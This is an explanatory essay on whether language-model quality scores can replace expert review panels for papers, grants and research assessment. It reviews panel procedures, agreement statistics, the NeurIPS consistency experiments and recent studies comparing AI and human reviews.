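# When AI quality scores can stand in for expert panels, and when they cannot

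## How expert panels judge quality and how models produce scores

An expert panel is a group of qualified people whose judgments, made separately or after discussion, are combined by an organisation into one decision. Journals choose papers this way, research funders choose proposals, and prize juries and publishers choose among manuscripts and finished books. Panels take a lot of skilled time, and some fields don't have enough reviewers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports that the big machine-learning conferences each get more than 10,000 papers a year and that reviewer numbers have not kept pace. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind products like ChatGPT, can rate the same material in minutes. A model score is a rating, ranking or accept/reject recommendation from such a program,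 and a model judge is a language model used to produce these scores.

People who run or study selection disagree about how to use model scores. Some would let the scores replace the panel. Others would have only people judge quality, even if models help with the surrounding work. Those in the middle would have models do a first pass over the submissions and leave the decisions to people.

### How a panel reaches a result

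In the simplest procedure, each expert reads the submission alone and gives it a number, and the organisation takes the mean or median. Heyard, Pina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* that many funders rank proposals this way, and they object that a plain average ignores how uncertain the ratings are. The result also depends a good deal on luck, since a proposal assigned to severe reviewers scores lower than an equally good one assigned to generous reviewers.

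The Swiss National Science Foundation has adopted a statistical correction for this. In the simplified form that Heyard and colleagues use, each rating is a sum:

rating = overall mean + quality of the proposal + habit of the reviewer + noise

Suppose the overall mean is 80 and a reviewer who usually scores five points low gives a proposal 82. The raw score puts the proposal two points above average, and correcting for the reviewer's harshness moves that estimate towards seven. The method also calculates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, and proposals whose range crosses the funding line go into a lottery.

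Other panels discuss the work before giving final scores. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does this for grant applications, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from its allergy and infectious-disease institute (NIAID). A few assigned reviewers score an application in advance, and the committee discusses it, which may change members' opinions. Every member then privately gives it a whole-number score from 1 (highest impact) to 9. The NIH averages these scores, rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so 1.34 becomes 13.

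In the European Union's procedure, by contrast, the group sets the final score itself, without using a formula to derive it from the earlier individual ratings. Under the European Commission's *Experts roles and tasks*, at least three experts normally write individual reports and then meet under a moderator to agree on one set of comments and scores. Their joint report records dissenting views. A further panel compares all the proposals in the call and handles cases where the experts could not agree.

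The Delphi method replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous feedback. The RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s, and a three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, define it by anonymity, repeated voting and controlled feedback. In the traditional form, members first propose statements and then vote on them. Each member sees the group's average next to their own vote and may change their vote in the next round. In the RAND/UCLA method, a hybrid that doctors use to judge whether a treatment is appropriate, 7 to 15 panelists rate alone, see a summary, discuss it and vote again.

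A Delphi study needs a rule for deciding when its panel has reached consensus. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% used percentage agreement, such as requiring 75% of members to choose the same part of the scale. Whether a study finds consensus depends partly on the rule and the scale. In one experiment they cite, the same 75% threshold produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point one. In another, participants were more likely to move towards the group when feedback showed agreement above 75%, so some of the convergence may reflect conformity rather than persuasion.

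### How a model produces a score

The most direct way to get a score from a model is to give it the submission and a written rubric that describes the criteria and the scale. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, took their rubric almost word for word from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. The rubric defines originality, significance and rigour, and a scale from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world leading). They gave the models the titles and abstracts of 2,780 health and life-science articles and had each model write a short report with a score.

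Models tend to use only a narrow part of the scale. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate 232 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 1 to 10. They chose the papers to cover the whole range of reviewers' scores, but 97% of the model's ratings fell between 6 and 8.

Comparing two items at a time avoids the scale altogether. The model reads two papers and picks the better one, and a statistical procedure turns many such picks into a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a hidden quality value and sets the chance that paper A beats paper B at

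P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two values. If a is 1 and b is 0, A wins with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.73. The procedure searches for the values that make the observed picks most likely. It does not need every pair: *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) recovered a good ranking from under 2% of the possible comparisons. The attraction, as Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, argue, is that comparisons suffer less when a model's scale drifts. If an update makes a model more generous to every paper, the better of two papers is still the better one. A ranking contains no acceptance line, however, so somebody has to decide how far down the list to go.

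Developers can also train a model on past submissions and their outcomes, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the record. Huang and Zhou cite early work by Kang and colleagues, who in 2018 predicted acceptance from features of the manuscript. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026), a trained model picks the better paper in each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit turns these choices into a ranking, and papers above a set rank count as accepted. The outcomes used for training may be accept/reject decisions, reviewers' average ratings or later citations, and a model that predicts one of these well may predict another badly.

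A simpler alternative is to put a few scored examples in the prompt. Thelwall and Mohammadi tried four, one for each star level, and found only weak evidence that they help. With the examples, the AI scores correlated more strongly with one author's own ratings in six of ten cases, and with the REF average of the department that submitted the article in nine of ten.

Whatever the method, the same prompt can yield a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Averaging several runs improves the scores. In Huang and Zhou's test, averaging five runs instead of using one raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with reviewers from 0.396 to 0.482, and Thelwall and Mohammadi found an improvement in all 16 of their comparisons. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) averages 30 runs for each article. Where the software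 reveals the model's internal probabilities, they can be used to calculate a weighted score instead of repeating runs. In an example from *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025), a model outputs three stars after assigning a probability of 0.6 to three and 0.4 to two, so the weighted score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. Averaging removes only random variation, so five ratings that are each two points too high will still average two points too high.

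### Critique, screening, ranking and decision

Discussions of "AI peer review" often conflate four different jobs. Writing a critique means naming a submission's strengths, errors and possible improvements. Screening removes or sorts submissions before full review. Ranking puts them in order of quality. The final decision determines what gets published or funded, and may depend on matters outside the ranking, such as the budget. Human institutions often separate these jobs. At the NIH, for example, the review committee scores an application, and one of the agency's institutes then decides whether to fund it.

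A model can write helpful comments on a piece of work and still badly misjudge its score. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites a large study in which 57.4% of researchers found comments from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, helpful. That result is evidence about the quality of GPT-4's critiques, but it doesn't show whether the model can score work accurately.

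A scoring method might also be useful for narrowing a large pool of papers but useless for picking a winner from a shortlist. Huang and Zhou compared five scoring methods with later citations. Among accepted papers, four of the five showed no reliable relation to citations, although reviewers' scores did. Any relation those four methods had to citations came from separating likely accepts from likely rejects. The exception was a method that scored papers in sets of five. The sample was small, with 74 accepted papers.

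The gap between ranking papers and deciding which to accept is the best documented of these. In the same study, rubric ratings and pairwise comparisons ordered the 232 papers about equally well. But with the acceptance line at 6, rubric ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below it, while pairwise comparisons rejected 66.4%. The rubric ratings were too high for that line. When Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's line so that it rejected the correct share, rubric ratings did slightly better.

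### Measures of agreement

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (exactly together). Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a panel ranks four papers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 2, and the formula 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)) gives 0.8. Correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall. If a panel gives three papers 3, 5 and 7 and a model gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1, but with a cutoff of 6 the panel accepts one paper and the model accepts two.

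For accept/reject decisions, the raw percentage of agreement is misleading when most submissions fail. A model that rejects everything agrees with a panel that rejects 80% of papers four times out of five. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose the panel and the model each accept 20 papers out of 100. If their decisions were unrelated, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of papers. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A model that rejects everything has a kappa of 0. Kappa between human reviewers of journal manuscripts averages about 0.17 in the research that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite.

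Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of judges, to incomplete sets of ratings, and to numerical scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. If two judges give one paper 2 and 3 and another paper 7 and 8, the squared difference within each paper is 1. The average squared difference across all six possible pairs of those four scores is 17.3, so alpha is 1 − 1/17.3, or 0.94. If the judges had instead given the first paper 2 and 7 and the second 3 and 8, the same four scores would yield an alpha of −0.44, which is worse than chance.

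AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted item scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. If a model gives two accepted papers 8 and 6 and three rejected papers 7, 5 and 4, the accepted papers score higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUC is calculated without an acceptance line, so it can look good even when the accept-or-reject decisions are poor. On Huang and Zhou's 232 papers, rubric ratings and comparisons had nearly the same AUC (0.682 and 0.672), but their kappas at the fixed acceptance line were 0.034 and 0.267.

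These figures also depend on the sample. The comparison method's kappa was 0.267 on papers spread evenly from worst to best, but 0.076 on the full ICLR pool, where most papers are borderline. Because experts disagree among themselves, a fairer standard than a perfect 1 is the held-out human baseline, which measures how well one panel member agrees with the combined rating of the others. At ICLR that correlation was 0.445, compared with 0.204 for the best GPT-4o-mini method on the full pool.

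### What "the panel's judgment" can mean

All of these measures compare a model with something the panel produced, which could be the average rating, the spread of ratings or the consensus. The average is the mean or median of the members' separate ratings. The spread is how those ratings are distributed, including whether the members split into camps. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 5 have the same average as ratings of 2, 2, 8 and 8, but an editor would want to know which set the panel gave. The consensus is a judgment that members share or come to accept, and it can differ from the average of their initial ratings.

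The difference is usually modest. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* (Pina, Buljan and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 75,000 proposals to the EU's Marie Curie research programme. For half of them, the score agreed after discussion was within two points of the average of the individual ratings, on a 100-point scale. The paper measures spread by the average deviation, the mean distance of the individual ratings from their average. Heyard and colleagues singled out two life-science proposals to the same programme because the final score was so far from what the separate ratings predicted. These two proposals show how far apart the three can be.

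| Proposal | Separate ratings | Average rating | Average deviation | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 call | 57.8, 91.8, 85.2 | 78.3 | 13.6 | 38 |
| 2019 call | 91.0, 86.0, 92.4 | 89.8 | 2.5 | 55 |

One expert rated the 2015 proposal much lower than the other two did, which was at least a warning. The three experts who rated the 2019 proposal agreed closely that it was excellent, so their ratings gave no warning. Both scores fell after missing supporting documents came up in the panel discussion. A model that gave the 2019 proposal 90 would have nearly matched the average rating but missed the panel's consensus by 35 points.

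## The case for replacing the panel with model scores

Expert review is slow and mostly unpaid, and two groups of experts who read the same submission often disagree about it. Supporters of replacement therefore argue that a model only needs to match the reviewers an editor can actually get. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, credits this idea to Paul Bloom, editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, who would compare AI with the median reviewer. Turner describes that reviewer as tired, overburdened and working for free.

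*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists many complaints about human review, including delays, trouble finding reviewers, low agreement among them, self-serving reports, missed errors and resistance to unorthodox findings. King and Worthington write that before their experiment, researchers had recommended AI only as a supplement to human reviewers.

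### What panels cost

The 2026 ICLR, an AI conference, needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference's programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. Much of the reviewing falls to graduate students and other early-career researchers.

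National assessments are expensive too. In the 2021 round of the UK's REF, about 900 field experts and 220 users of research took a year to score 185,594 pieces of work, and about £14 billion in grants depended on the results. For *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, Thelwall (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each score 107,212 journal articles from that round five times. The fees came to about $3,000, or roughly three cents an article for all ten scores. Thelwall gave the models only titles and abstracts, so their task was much smaller than the experts'.

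These savings wouldn't justify replacing panels if panels reliably picked the best work and models didn't. The case for replacement therefore also needs evidence that panels are unreliable. The best-known evidence comes from a conference that twice ran part of its selection process in duplicate.

### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but assigned the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise.

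Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with about five times as many papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). They duplicated each selected paper and assigned the two copies to different reviewers and chairs, who were not told about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
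| Accepted by only one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share decided differently | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its review. The committees agreed only a little more than they would have by chance, with a kappa of about 0.34 for the 2021 decisions.

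The 2021 disagreement rate counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements. Leaving them out raises the rate from 23.0% to 26.6%. But many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Chairs could mark a decision as one they would be willing to change, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted disagreements over such decisions as agreements, the rate fell to 16.0%. They also surveyed chairs whose committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

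The committees disagreed about more than borderline papers. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. Agreement was also worst among the top papers, the group from which a prize jury chooses. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists.

These results give supporters of replacement a modest target, since a model whose accepted papers overlap by half with a committee's does about as well as a second committee. Some systems may be getting close, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which its developers calibrated on ICLR 2025 reviews. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, its scores match a human reviewer's about as closely as a second human's would. Still, a single reviewer is an easier target than a committee, because averaging several reviewers cancels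 some of their individual quirks.

Like the Swiss funder, Cortes and Lawrence corrected the reviewers' scores in their data for each reviewer's harshness. They then split the remaining variation into the quality that all reviewers saw in a paper and the opinion of the individual reviewer. The variance was 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for individual opinion, so about half of the variation in the corrected scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. When they simulated two committees with this much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, one committee accepted about 63% of the papers the other accepted. That is higher than the half they observed in the real experiment, but within its margin of error.

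They don't conclude that review should become as consistent as possible. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Since any process makes mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that a type of paper one committee undervalues has a chance with another. This is a serious problem for the argument from inconsistency. A model that always gives the same score is more consistent than a panel, but if many journals used it, they would all reject any paper it wrongly scored low.

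Later results also make the 2014 panel's choices hard to defend. Seven years on, the reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations among 414 accepted papers (correlation 0.051). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this result helps the case for replacement more than the disagreement does, because it concerns whether the panel was right.

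### Model reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington compared AI with human reviewers working under much better conditions than the median reviewer. The papers reviewed came from rapidPeer, a service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit to a journal. Specialists choose reviewers from other universities, and the service pays them well to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study covers 134 human reviews of 124 submissions from 2019 to 2026, ten of which had two reviews.

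Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed every submission under two conditions. In the first, it worked from the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions to reviewers, without any tools. In the second, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each human review with Claude's review of the same paper, ranking the two overall and judging them in up to seven areas, such as methods, theory and use of sources. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times.

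GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order of the reviews, so neither won. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), which also reports that one of the paper's charts appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a difference the paper does not explain. Three former journal editors then compared ten pairs each, without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

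The AI reviews were also more accurate. A separate audit checked the reviews' claims about the papers against the manuscripts, using the version of Claude without web access. It found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 errors in 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and claims that nobody could verify were still included in the totals.

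An AI judge might favor another model's reviews merely for their writing style. King and Worthington tried to rule this out by using a judge from a different company, rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and comparing only reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead in the last two checks. The main ranking relied on the reviews alone, but in a later check GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript. According to Dolan, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs and never chose the human one in both orders.

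The computational biologist Heng Li is unconvinced, and in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI models reason similarly, which would make even a rival company's model a poor judge. The style check only partly answers this objection. Rewriting a human review changes its wording but not its substance, so if the reviewing and judging models favor the same kinds of advice, such as requests for extra analyses, the AI review will still have an advantage.

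Li's second objection is that the former editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they couldn't tell whether a review got the science right. The audit of claims partly addresses this because it compared the reviews with the manuscripts, but a review can be accurate in every detail and still miss a paper's most important problem.

Li would rather ask authors and reviewers, who he says generally prefer human reviews, but the evidence he cites is less clear. In one study, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors at AAAI's 2026 conference, however, preferred AI reviews in more categories, though they complained about nitpicking and weak judgment of the big picture.

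Li's point about workload is better supported. Journals normally require authors to answer every point in a review, and Li has seen AI produce more than 30 points on one paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a median of 36 concerns in reviews by a GPT model, compared with 11 in human reviews. The GPT reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers had raised, but most of that lead disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. RapidPeer let authors ignore advice they didn't find useful, so King and Worthington's results don't show how these reviews would work in a normal journal process.

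Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further criticisms, that almost all the papers were quantitative and that the former editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. He also repeats a complaint that a language model invented the dimensions on which it later judged the reviews. Dolan, however, describes the seven areas as rapidPeer's own and says the model only decided which of them applied to each paper.

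The most important limit is that the experiment compared only written critiques. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard. King and Worthington did not test accept/reject decisions or measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers. Their results are good evidence that a model can take over much of the work of advising authors, at least in the social sciences, but they don't show that its scores could be used to choose which papers to publish.

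King and Worthington's own proposals leave that choice with a person. In one version that Turner describes, a journal publishes an official prompt, and authors submit the resulting AI review with their paper and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements with it. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review made with a secret prompt, calls in human reviewers for hard cases, and makes the decision. This would replace most of the panel's work.

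### Model scores for published research

Thelwall's REF study tests model scores directly, but on articles that journals had already published. The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so Thelwall compared each article's model score with the average REF score of the department that submitted it. He then did the same with the article's citation count, adjusted for field and year.

GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.420 with the departmental averages, compared with 0.223 for citations. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.416 at a tenth of the price, and combining the two models' scores raised it to 0.444. GPT-4o did better than citations counted in early 2021 in 26 of the REF's 34 subject units. It still did better in 21 units when Thelwall used citations up to December 2024, which gave almost every article at least four years to collect them. GPT-4o had a statistically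 clear advantage in nine units, and citations had one only in physics.

Using departmental averages could make a model look either worse or better than it is. Every department submits work of varying quality, so even a perfect judge of individual articles would correlate imperfectly with the average, and the true agreement could be higher than 0.42. But a strong department might also specialise in topics that the model rates highly whatever the quality of the individual article, which would raise the correlation. In one subject unit, GPT-4o's correlation was higher than the theoretical maximum for a perfect judge of articles, which suggests that this does happen.

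The departmental results are also public, so they could have been in the models' training data. Thelwall thinks the models are unlikely to have linked the results to particular articles, and model scores also correlate with confidential scores. He cites a correlation of 0.66 for 51 articles by a single author. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* found moderate correlations with private ratings of 58 articles from one department at the University of Sheffield.

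These results show that a model score can beat a citation count, but they don't show that it can replace a panel. Citation counts are a crude measure and are of little use for an article that came out last month. Model scores are available on the day of publication, and Thelwall expects them to be most useful for recent work.

### A guess or an evaluation

Surprisingly, giving a model the full article doesn't seem to make its scores more accurate. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) sums up several earlier studies in which scores based on the title and abstract were about as accurate as scores based on the full text, or more accurate. This may be because the abstract already contains the main claims and the rest of the paper adds noise.

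An abstract may include the fact that a study had 5,000 participants, but a reader can't tell from it whether the analysis was right or a proof holds, and rigour is one of the three things that REF scores are meant to measure. A model with only the abstract must rely on what highly rated research usually looks like. Thelwall writes that ChatGPT "is only guessing at its quality". The written reports that came with the scores in the Sheffield study are consistent with this, since the human reviewers' comments were more specific and drew on knowledge of the field, while ChatGPT's were general and repetitive.

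A model that has the full text isn't necessarily guessing. Limited evidence cited in the Sheffield study suggests that Google's Gemini, unlike ChatGPT, scores papers better with it. The models in these two studies are also much older than the one King and Worthington used, which read whole manuscripts and made fewer false claims about them than paid experts did. But reading a paper accurately doesn't guarantee a sound score. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* describes a 2026 experiment in which a researcher reworded only the abstracts, trying to keep their meaning, and three models gave the full papers higher ratings.

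### Where a good guess is enough

A model's guess at an article's quality is most useful when averaged with many others. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, suggests using models to compare departments, countries or journals. Suppose a model's score for an article is typically wrong by 0.6 stars, and the errors are independent. The typical error of an average over n articles is then 0.6 / √n, which is 0.06 stars for 100 articles. Averaging does not remove errors that the articles share, however. ChatGPT gives some fields much higher scores than others, so comparing a physics department with a history department could be misleading however many articles each has.

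In most of these uses, the model would replace or supplement citation statistics rather than a panel. Even for the REF, where over 100,000 journal articles need scores, Thelwall proposes using model scores to support the experts, as citations already do in a minor way in some subjects. He also wants the experts to be reminded that the scores are guesses, because the accompanying reports sound plausible.

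Decisions about individuals are much harder to justify. A score of 3.05 stars means almost nothing by itself, because models bunch their scores together and tend to score higher than people do. It is useful only as a rank within a larger set of articles. Thelwall considers models more of a threat than a benefit in hiring and promotion until someone builds a system that produces properly scaled scores. Scores can also change when a company updates its model. He imagines a researcher who has 20 excellent papers according to one model and only five according to the next year's version.

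Choosing papers, grant proposals or prizewinners is closer to hiring than to comparing departments. Each mistake affects a particular author or applicant, and a correct decision about somebody else's work does not make up for it. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that panels make such mistakes too, but this supports replacing them only if the model's mistakes are no more frequent or damaging. Neither the REF correlations nor the comparison of written reviews can establish that.

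## The case for keeping the judgment with people

People who want to keep human judges make two arguments. The first is that current models judge submissions worse than people do, or differently in ways that matter. Better models could defeat this argument. The second is that even if a model never made a mistake, someone would still have to answer for its decisions, hear appeals against them and be able to change the standard behind them.

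### Two conditions for automation

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI systems should not write reviews. Any automated system, it argues, must preserve the variety of expert opinion found on a panel and must not let authors easily raise their scores without improving the science. Baumann and colleagues find that current models fail both conditions, since AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, and automatically rewriting a paper tends to raise its AI scores.

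They also answer the objection that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent. Like Cortes and Lawrence, they see an advantage in reviewers making different mistakes, whereas models trained on similar data are likely to make the same ones. They argue that nobody can show models are less biased, because there is no true measure of a paper's quality to check them against. They also say the hope that models will improve doesn't justify using a system that fails now.

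The condition about variety is open to question, because better models would weaken the case for variety as a way of catching mistakes, but not as a way of representing different views. If two reviewers disagree because one of them missed a mistake, the disagreement has no value in itself, and a model that caught every mistake would make other reviewers unnecessary for that purpose. But competent people also disagree about what makes work good, and a panel represents several of their views.

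### Predicting which papers get in

Baumann and colleagues also compared human and AI scores, using reviews from ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 15,899 of the conference's 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. For the 8,015 papers with at least one such review and at least one other, Baumann and colleagues averaged the two kinds of score separately and checked how well each average predicted acceptance. The AUC was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores.

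This comparison favored the human scores, because the conference's area chairs used them to make the decisions. If a chair accepted the papers with the highest scores, those scores would predict the decisions perfectly even if reviewers had assigned them at random. Chairs do follow the scores closely. According to *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), ranking papers by their average reviewer score predicted ICLR's decisions in 2019 and 2021 with an AUC of about 0.955. In 2019, the conference rejected 204 of the 205 papers that averaged 4 or less.

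The chairs also saw the AI-generated reviews, but they had a reason to discount them. In a retrospective on the conference, ICLR (2026) says it ran two detectors on every review, told chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to consider this when reporting low-quality reviews. Some of the gap between 0.822 and 0.710 may therefore be due to chairs trusting the scores in AI-generated reviews less.

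The number of reviews also affects the comparison. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so a paper with one AI review usually had about three human ones, which made the human average more reliable. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, a gap less than half the size of the original.

The software labeled "AI scores" by examining the text of each review, but a reviewer who had a model write the text may still have chosen the score. Nobody knows which models or instructions these reviewers used, so the comparison is weak evidence about a scoring system that a journal might design and test.

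Scores that the chairs never saw are better evidence about models. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 504 ICLR 2026 papers and predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71, the same as the AI reviews in Baumann's comparison. Yet its scores were closer to the reviewers' average than a held-out human reviewer's were. These results are compatible because a judge who gives most papers a middling score will usually be close to the average but will struggle to tell good papers from bad.

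*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports that AIPR, Georgantas's own reviewing tool, reached an AUC of 0.82 on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. On 100 of those papers, a version with a stronger model reached 0.87, and the same model with a one-paragraph prompt reached 0.80. However, ICLR had selected a sixth of the 300 papers for talks, a much larger share than at the conference itself. Such papers are easier to tell from rejected ones, so AIPR would probably do worse on an ordinary mix.

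The ICLR data don't show whether human reviewers judge papers better than AI does, or by how much. A fairer test would measure how well each kind of score predicts the decisions of a second committee that has seen neither.

### Leniency

Another common complaint is that models are too generous. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's own guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted less than 25% of submissions, though that rate covers the whole conference, not just these 137 papers. The models also strongly emphasized benevolence and tolerance of other people's views, which might explain some of the leniency.

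Raising the acceptance threshold can correct for generous scores, as in Huang and Zhou's test, but no threshold will help if good and bad papers get the same scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* tested three models on 50 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5 gave them an average of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.60 with the reviewers' averages. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, so its scores were useless for choosing between them. Leniency alone is therefore a weak reason to reject model scores, but models differ in whether they can separate good papers from bad.

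### Experts and authors as judges of AI reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews by their individual criticisms rather than by scores or decisions. Forty-five scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first judged whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and finally judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

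| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct points were important. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically clear lead over the best human in the last column. When the scientists rated each review as a whole, they judged GPT-5.2's at least equal to the best human's in 48.6% of cases.

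The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. This limit may have helped the models, since a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the trivial ones, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% on its significance.

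Most of the models' errors came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and supplements, or treating minor issues as serious. The models also made different criticisms from the human reviewers. Together, the three models commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point for only 46%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

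Their results fit that conclusion, but not the simpler claim that models are worse reviewers. The study also can't show whether a model could identify papers that should be rejected, because journals eventually published all 82 papers.

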